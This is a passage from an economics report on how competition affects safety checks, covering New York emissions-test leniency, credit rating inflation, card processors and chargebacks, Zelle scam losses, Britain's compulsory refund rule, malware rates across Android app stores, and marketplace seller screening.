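Small companies can share some fixed costs without having the same owner. The clearest example in the trial evidence is PhotoDNA, which one witness called "industry-standard". It turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A service that uses it to check uploads can detect images that others have already identified, even if its own staff have never seen them.

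Instagram's experience suggests that price is not the only barrier to using such a tool. A company still needs engineers to connect the tool to its systems and staff to deal with the matches. The database also can't recognise a new image or a conversation in which an adult is grooming a child.

Open-source moderation tools, which anyone can use and modify for free, similarly spread the cost of writing software, but they too need adapting to each service. The FTC argued that Meta had failed for years to customise its integrity tools for Instagram, though it owned both. A small firm with few engineers could have more trouble adapting software it didn't write. Publishing the code may also help abusers avoid detection.

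Outside vendors can supply labour as well as software. Instagram had very few employees before Meta bought it, but it could still buy some moderation from third-party reviewers. A vendor spreads its fixed costs over many clients. If it charged 50 cents per user a year for work that would otherwise require $100 million a year in fixed costs, any service with fewer than 200 million users would save money by hiring it.

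Instagram ran on Amazon's servers and reached 200 million users before moving to Meta's, which shows that a fast-growing service can rent some expensive systems instead of building them. Safety is harder to contract out because much of it depends on how the service works. For example, a vendor could have identified suspected groomers' accounts, but only Instagram could have stopped its algorithms from recommending children to them.

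## Inspection and payment firms whose customers want weaker checks

Many inspection firms have customers who want weaker checks, unlike a company that hires an outside vendor to find abuse. The owner of an old car wants it to pass its emissions test even if it pollutes too much, and a borrower wants a high credit rating even if its bonds are risky. When the inspector is lenient, other people breathe the fumes or lose money on the bonds. Customers who expect one inspector to be strict can go to another, so competition can reward lenient inspectors with more business.

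An inspector deciding whether to pass a car that should fail has to compare two amounts. Let *q* be how much more likely the customer is to leave if the car fails, *V* the profit from that customer's future business, and *e* the expected penalty for a false pass. Cheating pays if

*q* × *V* > *e*

Each additional nearby rival raises *q*, because an unhappy customer can go elsewhere. The penalty, *e*, depends on the law and on how often regulators catch cheats.

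### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. It fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most of them also repair cars, which earns them far more. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one model of Jeep, at a gross margin of about 50%. If a station loses one in twenty of these customers when it fails their cars, it gives up an average of $55 a year in profit per failed car, at least twice the price of the test.

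The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010, and counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each station. After they adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means each extra rival lets through about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival makes about three times as much difference as the average one, and the effect fades after the fifth or sixth.

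This study is observational, since nobody placed the stations at random. Its best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer by disconnecting the battery, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the car. The state allows two unfinished checks on cars from the 2000 model year or earlier and only one on newer cars, so erasing the record works better on the older ones. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.25 points higher for the older cars and almost no difference for the newer ones. Most differences between neighbourhoods would have affected both groups, although older cars fail more often, so their pass rates have more room to reflect any such difference.

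Competition also made no clear difference to the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. This fits the idea that stations are lenient with the customers they fear losing.

The data also include 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that these stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, but the estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, nine times as large as the main effect. Crowded areas therefore probably differ in ways the adjustments missed. If those differences also lower pass rates at ordinary stations, the study understates the effect of competition, but it can't show whether they do.

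New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom. But among stations without rivals, new ones were almost one point stricter than established ones. On these estimates, a new station was more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles.

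The penalty for cheating appears to have been too small to prevent it. In 2010 the state revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of another 109.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the market until a smaller one, Fitch, expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

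Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with an increase in ratings equivalent to raising one company in five by one step, such as from A− to A. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same company, the estimate fell to one in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17.

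The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated as safe to default within three years in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn attribute this to a weaker incentive to protect reputation, as Klein and Leffler's argument predicts. An agency that expects to share its future business with another rival has less to lose from a poor reputation. Mistakes also take a long time to show, since agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. Companies could not simply pick the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all publicly issued corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

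This result is less certain than the emissions-test result. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the expansion. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market, corrected for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

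Research on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, another agency, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so a lenient competitor doesn't always lead others to be lenient too. Pressure from regulators also made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings, as we would expect if it made inflating them less worthwhile.

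Who pays also seems to matter. Becker and Milbourn contrast credit ratings with share analysts' forecasts. The investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly, and other researchers have found that competition improves them. But issuers' payments can't explain everything. Another study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with a single established agency. A second inspector may help by exposing the first one's mistakes, but adding a third may do little except increase the pressure to please customers.

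### How a card processor gains from a risky merchant

Payment companies also inspect their customers, because they decide which merchants can accept cards. When a shopper pays by card, the bank that issued the card sends the money through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer. A processor usually handles the technical work and often signs up the merchant too. Each company takes a fee from the sale, so it also earns money when a merchant sells worthless diet pills.

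A shopper who has been cheated can dispute the payment. The card-issuing bank then reverses it (a chargeback), and the acquirer recovers the money from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer or the processor bears the loss, depending on their contract. Acquirers and processors therefore have a stronger reason to reject a fraudulent merchant than a garage has to fail a car that pollutes too much.

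But this gives them no reason to care about victims who never complain. Suppose a merchant takes $1 million for useless pills and disappears, and buyers dispute only 3% of the payments. A processor that charged an 8% fee has earned $80,000 and must cover $30,000 in chargebacks. It makes $50,000 before its other costs, while the remaining buyers lose $970,000. A stricter processor would lose the $50,000 to a rival by turning the merchant away. Processors can also reduce their own risk by holding back part of the merchant's revenue as a deposit, but this doesn't stop the merchant from selling useless pills.

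The card networks limit how far processors can compete by weakening checks. Visa and Mastercard track disputes and fraud, fine acquirers whose merchants exceed limits, and can exclude those that don't improve. For years, Mastercard's rules have treated a merchant as excessive if it receives at least 100 chargebacks in a month and they reach 1.5% of the previous month's transactions. Acquirers must also check new merchants against a shared list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped.

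Few merchants can do without Visa and Mastercard, so a lax processor can't escape these rules by moving to another network. The fines raise *e* for all processors, so a strict processor has less reason to fear that a rival will accept the merchants it rejects. Two dominant networks can therefore hold hundreds of competing acquirers and processors to a common minimum standard. This inference comes from how the rules work, not from an estimate of how much fraud they prevent.

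Card networks' limits on chargebacks can miss fraud because many victims never dispute the payment. If a merchant cheats one customer in ten, and one victim in ten disputes the payment, chargebacks come to 1% of transactions, which is under Mastercard's limit. The networks also earn fees on fraudulent sales, so they have some reason not to set the limit too low.

### The 2025 removals of adult games

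The same concentration lets payment companies block legal sales. In July 2025 Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, removed some adult games, and a smaller shop, itch.io, hid all of its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had been urging payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Many of the games that itch.io hid involved neither.

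Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had raised the matter and cited Mastercard's rule against sales that might damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a processor that risks a fine under a vague rule may refuse anything doubtful without waiting for an order from the card network.

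A card network loses very little when its rules lead a processor to block a lawful game, because the buyer will keep using the card for everything else. The game's developer may lose most of its income. Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers reflected the opposite incentive, because keeping fraudsters cost the company much less than losing honest customers. Competition among processors does little to protect the developer, because all processors must follow the same rules.

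### Zelle's launch

Payments between individuals often lack even the protection of a chargeback. Zelle is an American service that instantly sends money between bank accounts using only the recipient's phone number or email address. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services, and launched Zelle in 2017 to compete with payment apps such as Venmo and Cash App.

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Early Warning Services and three of its owners, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), the CFPB alleged that the banks saw payment apps as a threat and rushed Zelle to market without effective protection against fraud. Customers of the three banks had complained of losing more than $870 million.

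The complaint describes several weaknesses in Zelle's design. The network's rules required banks to show a sender only the recipient's first name. Users could register misleading email addresses, including some that appeared to belong to the banks. A fraudster could link five addresses or phone numbers to one account, so when a victim reported one, the others still worked. The fraudster could also move them to an account at another bank, which might not know about the earlier reports because the banks did not always share them.

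Some of these weaknesses came from features that also made Zelle convenient. The Venmo users the banks hoped to attract wanted to sign up quickly and send money at once, and most would never deal with a fraudster. Their preference for speed could push competing services toward weaker checks, even though they did not want weak checks in the way that the owner of a dirty car does.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The CFPB dropped its case in March 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then sued Early Warning Services under state law in August 2025. The American Bankers Association filed a brief asking the court to dismiss that case (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*, 2026). On July 20, 2026, the judge let nearly all of the case proceed. She had to assume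 at this stage that the state's factual allegations were true, so the decision is not a finding against the company (Consumer Finance Monitor, *New York court refuses to dismiss attorney general's sweeping fraud case*, 2026). Zelle plans to appeal.

Zelle calls James's lawsuit a political stunt. A spokesperson told The Record that more than 99.95% of transactions were completed without a report of a scam or fraud. Bank of America said that more than 99.5% went through without incident, and objected to "huge new costs" for the 2,200 banks and credit unions on the network, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Sues Zelle and 3 Owner Banks, Alleging Insufficient Safeguards*. There could still be many victims at these rates. Zelle handled more than 1.7 billion transfers in the first half of 2024, so a rate of 0.05% would mean about 850,000 reports.

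Competition with Venmo could explain a hurried launch, but it is a poor explanation for any long delay in adding safeguards. James alleges that Early Warning Services adopted basic safeguards only in 2023, four years after proposing them and after the CFPB and members of Congress had begun investigating, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026). By then Zelle had overtaken both Venmo and Cash App, so the competitive pressure had eased. Its seven owners also set the network's rules together, so they could have tightened them without losing customers to one another.

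### Who paid for scams on Zelle

The banks had little financial reason to hurry, because their customers bore most of the losses. American law requires a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise, such as one made by a hacker. Courts have held that it does not require a refund when a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money. *A Fast and Easy Way to Lose Money* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used the banks' data to count refunds. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase refunded three of the 41,390 Zelle payments its customers reported as scams, and Wells Fargo refunded none of 25,061.

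The report also found that from 2019 to 2022, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo refunded 26% of the money customers disputed on Zelle, compared with an average of 47% for credit cards and 36% for debit cards. The banks faced much the same competition for account holders in each case but different refund rules, which suggests that the rules mattered. However, customers may also dispute card payments for reasons that are easier to prove, such as an online order that never arrived.

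A legal duty to refund did not guarantee that customers got their money back. The three banks refunded 62% of customers who disputed payments as unauthorised in 2019, but only 38% in 2023. Some of the rejected claims may have been false. But the law lets each bank investigate its own customers' claims, so a bank can reduce its liability by rejecting them, without reducing fraud. The subcommittee found that the banks gave their staff wide discretion and told customers little about how they decided.

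Zelle's network rules resembled those of the card networks, but the penalties were far smaller. Six of the seven banks that owned Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, broke the limits on fraud and scams at least once in 26 months. Wells Fargo paid a fee of $25,000, and Early Warning Services charged Bank of America $30,000. Wells Fargo's customers had complained of losing more than $220 million since Zelle's launch. Early Warning Services may have found it hard to punish its owners, whereas Visa and Mastercard no longer belong to the banks they supervise.

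In June 2023 Zelle began requiring banks to refund victims of certain scams in which the fraudster impersonates a bank, company or government office. Zelle describes this as going beyond federal law. In its first six months, the rule covered 15% to 20% of all reported scams, and banks refunded $18.3 million under it. Because the rule applied to every bank on the network, none could save money by offering less. But it left out most scams, so most of the losses stayed with customers.

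Zelle argues that a broader duty would amount to "guaranteed payouts" for criminals and encourage more scams. Customers who expect a refund may take less care, and some may invent a loss. It is hard to tell from American data whether these effects outweigh the extra effort by banks, because no American rule has required banks to refund most scam victims.

### Compulsory refunds in Britain

Britain has had such a rule since October 7, 2024. Before then, many banks followed a voluntary code on refunds for authorised push payment scams. Despite competing for customers, some refunded a far smaller share of losses than others. The regulator began publishing comparisons in 2023, but few people are likely to choose a bank based on how it handles refunds for scams they don't expect to fall for.

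Under the new rule, a bank must refund the victim within five working days in most cases, up to £85,000. It can deduct up to £100 and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers.

Because the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank split the cost of refunds equally, the rule changes the incentives of both. Suppose holding suspicious payments for a day would cost the sending bank £3 million a year and prevent £10 million in losses. A bank that voluntarily refunded 24% of losses, and paid for those refunds alone, would save only £2.4 million, so it would not adopt the measure. Under the new rule it would save £5 million, so it would adopt it. The fraudster's bank, which previously paid nothing in this example, would now also save £5 million from any check on new accounts that prevented the same losses.

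But the split can weaken a generous bank's incentive to prevent losses. A bank that used to refund 85% of losses would have saved £8.5 million by preventing £10 million of them, but under the new rule it saves only £5 million. It would therefore no longer pay £6 million for a measure that prevents those losses. Both banks have a reason to act under the rule, though neither bears the whole loss.

Victims got back much more of their money after the rule took effect. In its first three months, payment firms refunded 86% of the money lost in claims it covered, compared with the 60% that the largest banking groups had refunded earlier in 2024. These figures are not fully comparable, because the 86% excludes scams outside the rule, such as those involving international payments.

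The effect on losses is less clear. The trade body UK Finance recorded losses to these scams of about £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. In the first half of 2025, losses were £258 million, 12% more than a year earlier, while the number of cases fell by 8%. This rise is consistent with Frontier Economics' finding that the rule reduced losses, because Frontier compared actual losses with an estimate of losses without the rule. Much of the rise came from investment scams, in which victims tend to lose large amounts. The £85,000 limit gives banks less reason to prevent the largest of these. The fall in cases is some evidence against Zelle's prediction that guaranteed refunds would lead to many more scams.

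The effect of liability under the refund rule is difficult to isolate because other measures applied to many of the same firms at almost the same time. At the end of October 2024, British banks also gained the right to delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours. They had already been improving their fraud detection for years, partly because the regulator was publishing their records.

The number of competitors, however, is an unlikely explanation. Frontier found no sign that firms had left because of the rule, and nothing suggests that many entered, so refunds rose sharply while the market's structure hardly changed. The law therefore clearly mattered more for refunds than the number of firms did. Frontier's estimate supports the same conclusion for fraud losses, but with much less certainty.

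Liability may also change the effect of competition. Under the voluntary code, a bank could cut costs by refunding less than its rivals, and few customers would notice. When every bank must refund victims, preventing fraud becomes the cheaper way to cut costs, and a bank that does this well can offer customers better terms. The emissions stations and rating agencies had no comparable reason to be strict, because they did not have to compensate the people who breathed the pollution or bought the bonds.

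Banks may become too cautious, because they pay half the cost of a scam they fail to stop but very little when they delay an honest customer's house deposit or close an innocent person's account. Competition can limit this, because honest customers notice a blocked payment at once and can move to another bank. Game developers did not have this option in 2025, because every processor available to them had to follow the same networks' rules.

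## App stores: one gatekeeper or several

Phone makers can shut out a software developer much as card networks can shut out a merchant. An iPhone runs only apps that carry Apple's digital signature. Android phones normally accept apps only from Google Play or the phone maker's own store, though owners can change a setting to install others. This control makes Apple and Google gatekeepers, firms whose approval others need to reach customers. The European Union, Japan and Brazil have made Apple admit rival app stores, and Apple says this exposes its customers to more malware and fraud.

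### How a store checks apps

A store usually starts by checking the developer's identity, so that someone it has banned can't easily return under a new name. Software then scans the app for known malicious code. Some stores also have people examine the apps that the scan flags as suspicious, and Apple uses human reviewers as well as scans. After release, a store can withdraw an app that turns out to be harmful. The maker of the operating system can also stop installed copies from opening.

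Apple and Google also take a commission on sales, so they have financial reasons, unrelated to safety, to obstruct rivals. South Korea fined the two companies a combined 63.7 billion won ($47.6 million), partly for unfairly delaying app reviews, according to Japan Today's *South Korea fines Google and Apple over unfair app market practices*. Developers can't easily tell whether a review is taking a long time because it is careful or because the company is deliberately delaying it.

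### Would stores compete on safety?

If a phone could use several app stores, a user who got malware from one could switch to another. Stores would then have a reason to check apps carefully, and one might specialise in apps that are safe for children.

But when malware quietly steals passwords, the victim can't tell which store it came from. Stores also earn commission from developers, some of whom want weak checks, so a store could attract business by being lenient, as New York's emissions-testing garages did.

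A lenient store is useful to a malicious developer only if people use it. Suppose a strict store with a billion users lets through 5% of malicious apps, while a lenient one with 50 million users lets through 50%. On average, a malicious app submitted to the strict store can reach 50 million people, compared with 25 million through the lenient one. The developer will therefore try the strict store, and can submit the app to the lenient one too. In this example, the lenient store adds to the total harm without drawing any attacks away from the strict one.

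### Google Play and the Chinese stores

Google Play is not available in China, where many Android stores compete. In *Beyond Google Play*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected details of 6.2 million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese stores in August 2017. They obtained the files for 4.5 million of these apps and scanned them with a service that runs more than 60 antivirus programs. The table counts an app as malware if at least ten programs flagged it, and as fake if it copies the name of a popular app. The last column shows how much of the malware had disappeared when the researchers checked again eight months later.

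| Store | Downloads (billions) | Malware | Fake apps | Malware gone after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 193 | 2.1% | 0.03% | 84% |
| Huawei | 83 | 4.7% | 0.33% | 27% |
| Wandoujia | 38 | 8.0% | 0.39% | 35% |
| Tencent Myapp | 82 | 11.2% | 0.53% | 9% |
| Sougou | 3 | 16.5% | 1.83% | 24% |
| PC Online | 0.2 | 24.0% | 1.89% | 0.01% |

Google Play had the least malware of the 17 stores and removed the most. This doesn't show that competition made the Chinese stores worse, because they also served different developers in a different country under different laws. Some of the apps counted as malware may have been harmless. One large store, 360 Market, required developers to disguise their code with its own tool, and antivirus programs sometimes flag apps that use such tools.

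Comparing the Chinese stores with one another is more informative, because they competed for the same users. Their malware rates ranged from 4.7% to 24%, so competition had not pushed them towards a common standard, high or low. Among the stores with download figures, the two least-used had the highest malware rates. Users may have avoided them because of the malware, or small stores may have been unable to afford good checks. But a high rate did not always keep users away, as the phone maker OPPO's store had 57 billion downloads even though 16.4% of its apps were malware.

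Users could not have learned much about malware from the stores' stated policies. Fourteen of the Chinese stores said they vetted apps, and two, PC Online and HiApk, did not. PC Online had the most malware, but HiApk had slightly less than Tencent, which said it used human reviewers.

The stores also failed to act on each other's discoveries. Wang and colleagues found 11,623 malicious apps that had disappeared from Google Play and had also been listed in at least one Chinese store. More than 70% of them were still available in a Chinese store at the end of the study.

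### Unwanted apps on people's phones

Many apps in a store's catalogue have hardly any users, so a catalogue is a poor guide to what people install. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, used records from 12 million Android phones between June and September 2019 to trace the source of 412 million installations. They called an app "unwanted" if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, so the term covers nuisances such as aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

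About 0.6% of the app files that people installed from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other stores and 3.8% from web browsers. These figures count each file once, however many people installed it. The gap is smaller when every installation is counted, with an installation from another store about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. But Google Play had by far the most users, so it still supplied 67.5% of unwanted installations and 87.2% of all installations, compared with 10.4% and 5.7% from other stores.

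The other stores differed greatly. Amazon's rate was 0.7%, almost as low as Google Play's, so a rival store can be nearly as safe as the gatekeeper's. Huawei's rate was 11.7%, the highest of the ten large stores compared, although Wang and colleagues had found it the safest Chinese store. The definition of a bad app could explain much of this reversal. In Wang and colleagues' data, Huawei had the lowest rate in China when ten antivirus programs had to flag an app for it to count as bad, but the highest of all 17 stores when one was enough.

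Some unwanted apps came from phone makers and mobile networks. Software they preinstalled on phones carried out 0.4% of app installations but 6% of unwanted ones. Kotzias and colleagues think advertisers probably paid for many of these. A company that controls what a phone can install may use that control to make money at its customers' expense.

These are correlations in data from one security company's customers, few of them in China. People who use unofficial stores may also look for riskier apps, such as pirated games, and would face more malware whichever store they used.

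Both studies are old. More recently, Google has said that malware is 90 times more prevalent in apps from outside sources than on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification*. In the 2019 data, files from web browsers were only about six times as likely to be unwanted, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Google counts only malware. Google also has an interest in the answer, and used its figure to argue for a new rule that gives it more control over other stores.

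### Competition between apps in one store

The evidence is more favourable to competition between apps within a store. *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets* (Kesler, Kummer and Schulte, 2019) followed more than 1.5 million apps on Google Play for over two years. It identified each app's rivals from the similar apps that Google Play suggests, and estimated market shares from installations and ratings. To measure data collection, it looked at 25 sensitive permissions, such as access to the user's location or contacts, according to *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*, a summary by ZEW, the institute that published the study.

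Apps in more concentrated markets collected more data, as did apps with larger market shares. All the apps were subject to Google's rules, so differences between stores can't explain the result. The pattern also held in tests that used changes in competition caused by outside events, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation alone. But an app can request a permission without misusing data, and a popular app may need more permissions because it has more features.

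*Competition and Privacy* (2026) cites other research in which larger firms collected less sensitive data than smaller ones. Both findings can be true, because a small developer may dominate a niche such as guitar tuners, while each of a large company's apps may have many rivals.

Competition between apps can protect privacy in a way that competition between stores may not. Someone who dislikes a torch app that asks for their contacts can choose another on the same screen, but changing stores takes more effort, and the new store may be no better. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 65% of apps on Google Play requested permissions they did not use, compared with roughly 82% in the Chinese stores.

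### Rival stores on the iPhone

Apple began allowing rival app stores in the European Union in 2024 to comply with the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on gatekeepers. It did the same in Japan in December 2025 and in Brazil in June 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *AltStore PAL now available in Brazil*). Australia has ordered Apple to allow rival stores from March 2027, but Apple plans to appeal (Mehrotra, 2026, *Australia is forcing Apple to loosen its grip on iPhone app distribution*). Americans still could not use them in July 2026 (Shukla, 2026, *iPhone Owners In Brazil Can Now Do Something US Users Still Can't*).

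Apple still checks every iPhone app, wherever people get it. This basic check, which Apple calls notarization, combines automated scans with human review. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* says the check looks for malware, serious bugs, secret collection of private data, and false claims about what an app does or costs. Apple can also disable an installed app that turns out to contain known malware.

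Apple's full review also enforces rules on content and business practices, but apps in rival stores don't have to meet these. In Japan, rival stores can set their own content rules and must handle fraud prevention, customer support and refunds themselves, according to MacRumors' *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More* (2025). Stores therefore compete on everything above the minimum Apple sets.

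There is little evidence that allowing rival app stores has harmed users. When Apple opened the iPhone to them in Japan, it warned of malware, fraud and scams, but the only European example it gave was that the law there had allowed new kinds of apps, "including pornography apps" (Apple, 2025). Such apps may worry parents, but they reflect different content rules rather than a failure to stop malware. Apple opposed the change and had a strong reason to mention any serious malware outbreak, so its silence is weak evidence that none had occurred.

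Low use of the rival stores would also hide most of the harm. Eight Japanese organisations complained in August 2026 that alternative stores and payment methods had not caught on, according to ケータイ Watch's *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え* (2026). If 1% of installations moved to stores that were 2.4 times as risky, the ratio from the 2019 Android data, unwanted installations would rise by only 1.4%, which would be hard to detect in national figures.

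The different opening dates could support a better test. Researchers could compare iPhones in Europe, Japan and Brazil with those in the United States, before and after each opening. They would need access to data from the phones. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of unofficial iPhone stores in Iran, notes that researchers have studied iPhone stores less than Android ones.

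### The security defence in court

American courts have considered the security argument in two cases brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Apple's control over distribution had security benefits, and rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. An appeals court upheld this part of her decision in 2023 because Epic had not proved that a less restrictive system would work as well.

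But Gonzalez Rogers also found that Apple could separate reviewing apps from selling them. It could check an app and return it to the developer, who could then distribute it through another store. The judge was predicting how such a system might work, since Apple did not then allow rival stores on the iPhone. Apple now does something close to this in Europe.

She did order Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In April 2025 she ruled that Apple had disobeyed, partly by showing people an alarming warning when they followed a link to pay elsewhere. She cited internal messages in which staff discussed making the wording sound scary. Warnings can protect people from fraud, but a gatekeeper can also use them to protect its commission. The Coalition for App Fairness's *DMA Health Check* (2026) made a similar complaint about Apple's warnings in Europe, though the coalition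 represents developers who want better terms from Apple.

Google lost its case against Epic in December 2023, when a jury found that it had maintained an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. Google had argued that its restrictions kept users safe. In 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and let them offer Google Play's apps. Google could still check these stores and their apps for security, but if anyone objected, it had to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary. Any fee for the checks had to be based on their cost. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed changing the order so that approved stores would be easy to install from the web.

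Neither case measured whether rival stores increase harm. The courts did agree that a gatekeeper may have a legitimate interest in security, and Donato's order put the burden on Google to justify each check. In Europe, Apple lost its court challenges to the gatekeeper rules in July 2026, though it could still appeal on points of law, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

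### Google's identity check for every store

Google tightened its control over Android while Apple was loosening its control over the iPhone. Developers must now prove their identity to Google and register their apps, including those they distribute only through other stores. The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 for seven participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It will spread to other countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to apps from any source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

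The rule is meant to make bans last, and doesn't require Google to inspect what an app does. Kotzias and colleagues saw developers of unwanted apps spread them across many accounts, so that if a store closed one account, the others survived. A banned developer will return if the expected earnings before the next ban exceed the cost of a new identity. Suppose a malicious app earns $2,000 before Google removes it. Returning is profitable if a new account is free or requires only $500 in stolen identity documents, but not if a convincing false identity costs $5,000.

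Applying the same rule to every store also prevents any store from attracting developers by offering anonymity. Students and hobbyists can skip the identity check, but they can then share an app with at most 50 devices. This limits the damage an anonymous app can do without banning it.

Android users who want to install an unregistered app from outside the app store must go through several steps, including a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The wait makes it harder for a fraudster on a call to pressure someone into installing malware immediately. British banks can delay suspicious payments for a similar reason.

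Opponents say the rule will let Google decide who may supply its competitors. The campaign Keep Android Open reports that F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, considers the rule an "existential threat". People can still install unregistered apps after the wait, so the campaign overstates its case when it says they can't opt out. Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations, by Google's count, so most users will notice little change. The rule burdens small developers who can't or won't register, and the people who want their apps.

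The rule has been in force for only two months, too short to judge its effect on malware. Comparing the first four countries with the rest of the world before the wider launch in January could be useful. But if malware moves to countries without the rule, the comparison could make the rule look more effective than it was.

### A common minimum with competing stores

A common check can coexist with rival stores, as it has on iPhones in Europe since 2024, and it makes the weakest store less dangerous. In the earlier example, a strict store lets through 5% of malicious apps and a lenient one lets through 50%. If a common check first removes 80% of them, and each store still catches the same share of the rest, these figures fall to 1% and 10%. The benefit will be smaller if the common check and the stores' own checks use similar tools, because an app that gets past one will probably get past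 the other.

The minimum must cover harms that users can't see, such as stolen passwords. Stores can reasonably differ on matters that users can judge for themselves, such as whether to sell legal pornography. Fraud is harder to classify. In Europe, Apple checks apps for "egregious fraud", which leaves less obvious scams to the rival stores. A store that doesn't have to refund victims may do little to stop those scams, just as American banks did little about scams on Zelle.

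A shared list of malicious apps would also help. The Chinese stores would have learned from it about thousands of apps that Google Play had already dropped. Each store could still investigate a listed app before acting, since one store's mistake would otherwise shut a developer out of all of them.

The hardest problem is deciding who should run the check. Apple and Google have the technical control to enforce it, but they compete with the stores whose apps they examine. They can delay approvals, demand unnecessary information or charge too much. In Europe, Apple takes 5% of digital sales made through rival stores, so developers with higher sales pay more even if their apps take no more work to check. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) points out that developers who want other stores are trying to avoid such charges, not to distribute malware.

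Donato's approach limits fees to the cost of the checks and makes the gatekeeper justify its requirements. This deals with this conflict more directly than a general duty to admit rivals, but it still relies on someone outside the company to notice an unjustified delay or rejection. Without that supervision, a minimum check could protect users from malware but leave them with only one store worth using.

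## Marketplaces: screening sellers, drivers and members

Like app stores, online marketplaces must decide whether to admit each new seller, but most have no gatekeeper above them to set a minimum check. Ride-hailing companies make a similar decision about drivers, and dating apps about members. A marketplace that turns away a good applicant loses commission and leaves its customers with less to choose from, but admitting a bad one may drive customers away.

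### What a check is worth

Suppose each seller brings a marketplace $300 a year in commission and another $100 because buyers like a wide selection. A dishonest seller brings in the same $400 but drives away buyers whose future purchases would have earned the marketplace $2,000. If *q* is the share of applicants who are dishonest, a check that catches them all is worth

*q* × (trust lost − commission − value of variety)

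per applicant. With one dishonest applicant in 20, that is 0.05 × (2,000 − 300 − 100) = $80, so the marketplace will pay for a check that costs $50.

Competition can make the same check unprofitable. A price war that halves the marketplace's margin halves all three amounts, so the check is worth $40. A race to offer the widest selection also lowers the check's value, to $45 if variety becomes worth $800 per seller. Sellers who multi-home, meaning they already trade on a rival site, may not bother with a slow check. If 10% of honest applicants give up, the marketplace loses 0.95 × 0.10 × $400 = $38 per applicant, which reduces the value of the check from $80 to $42.

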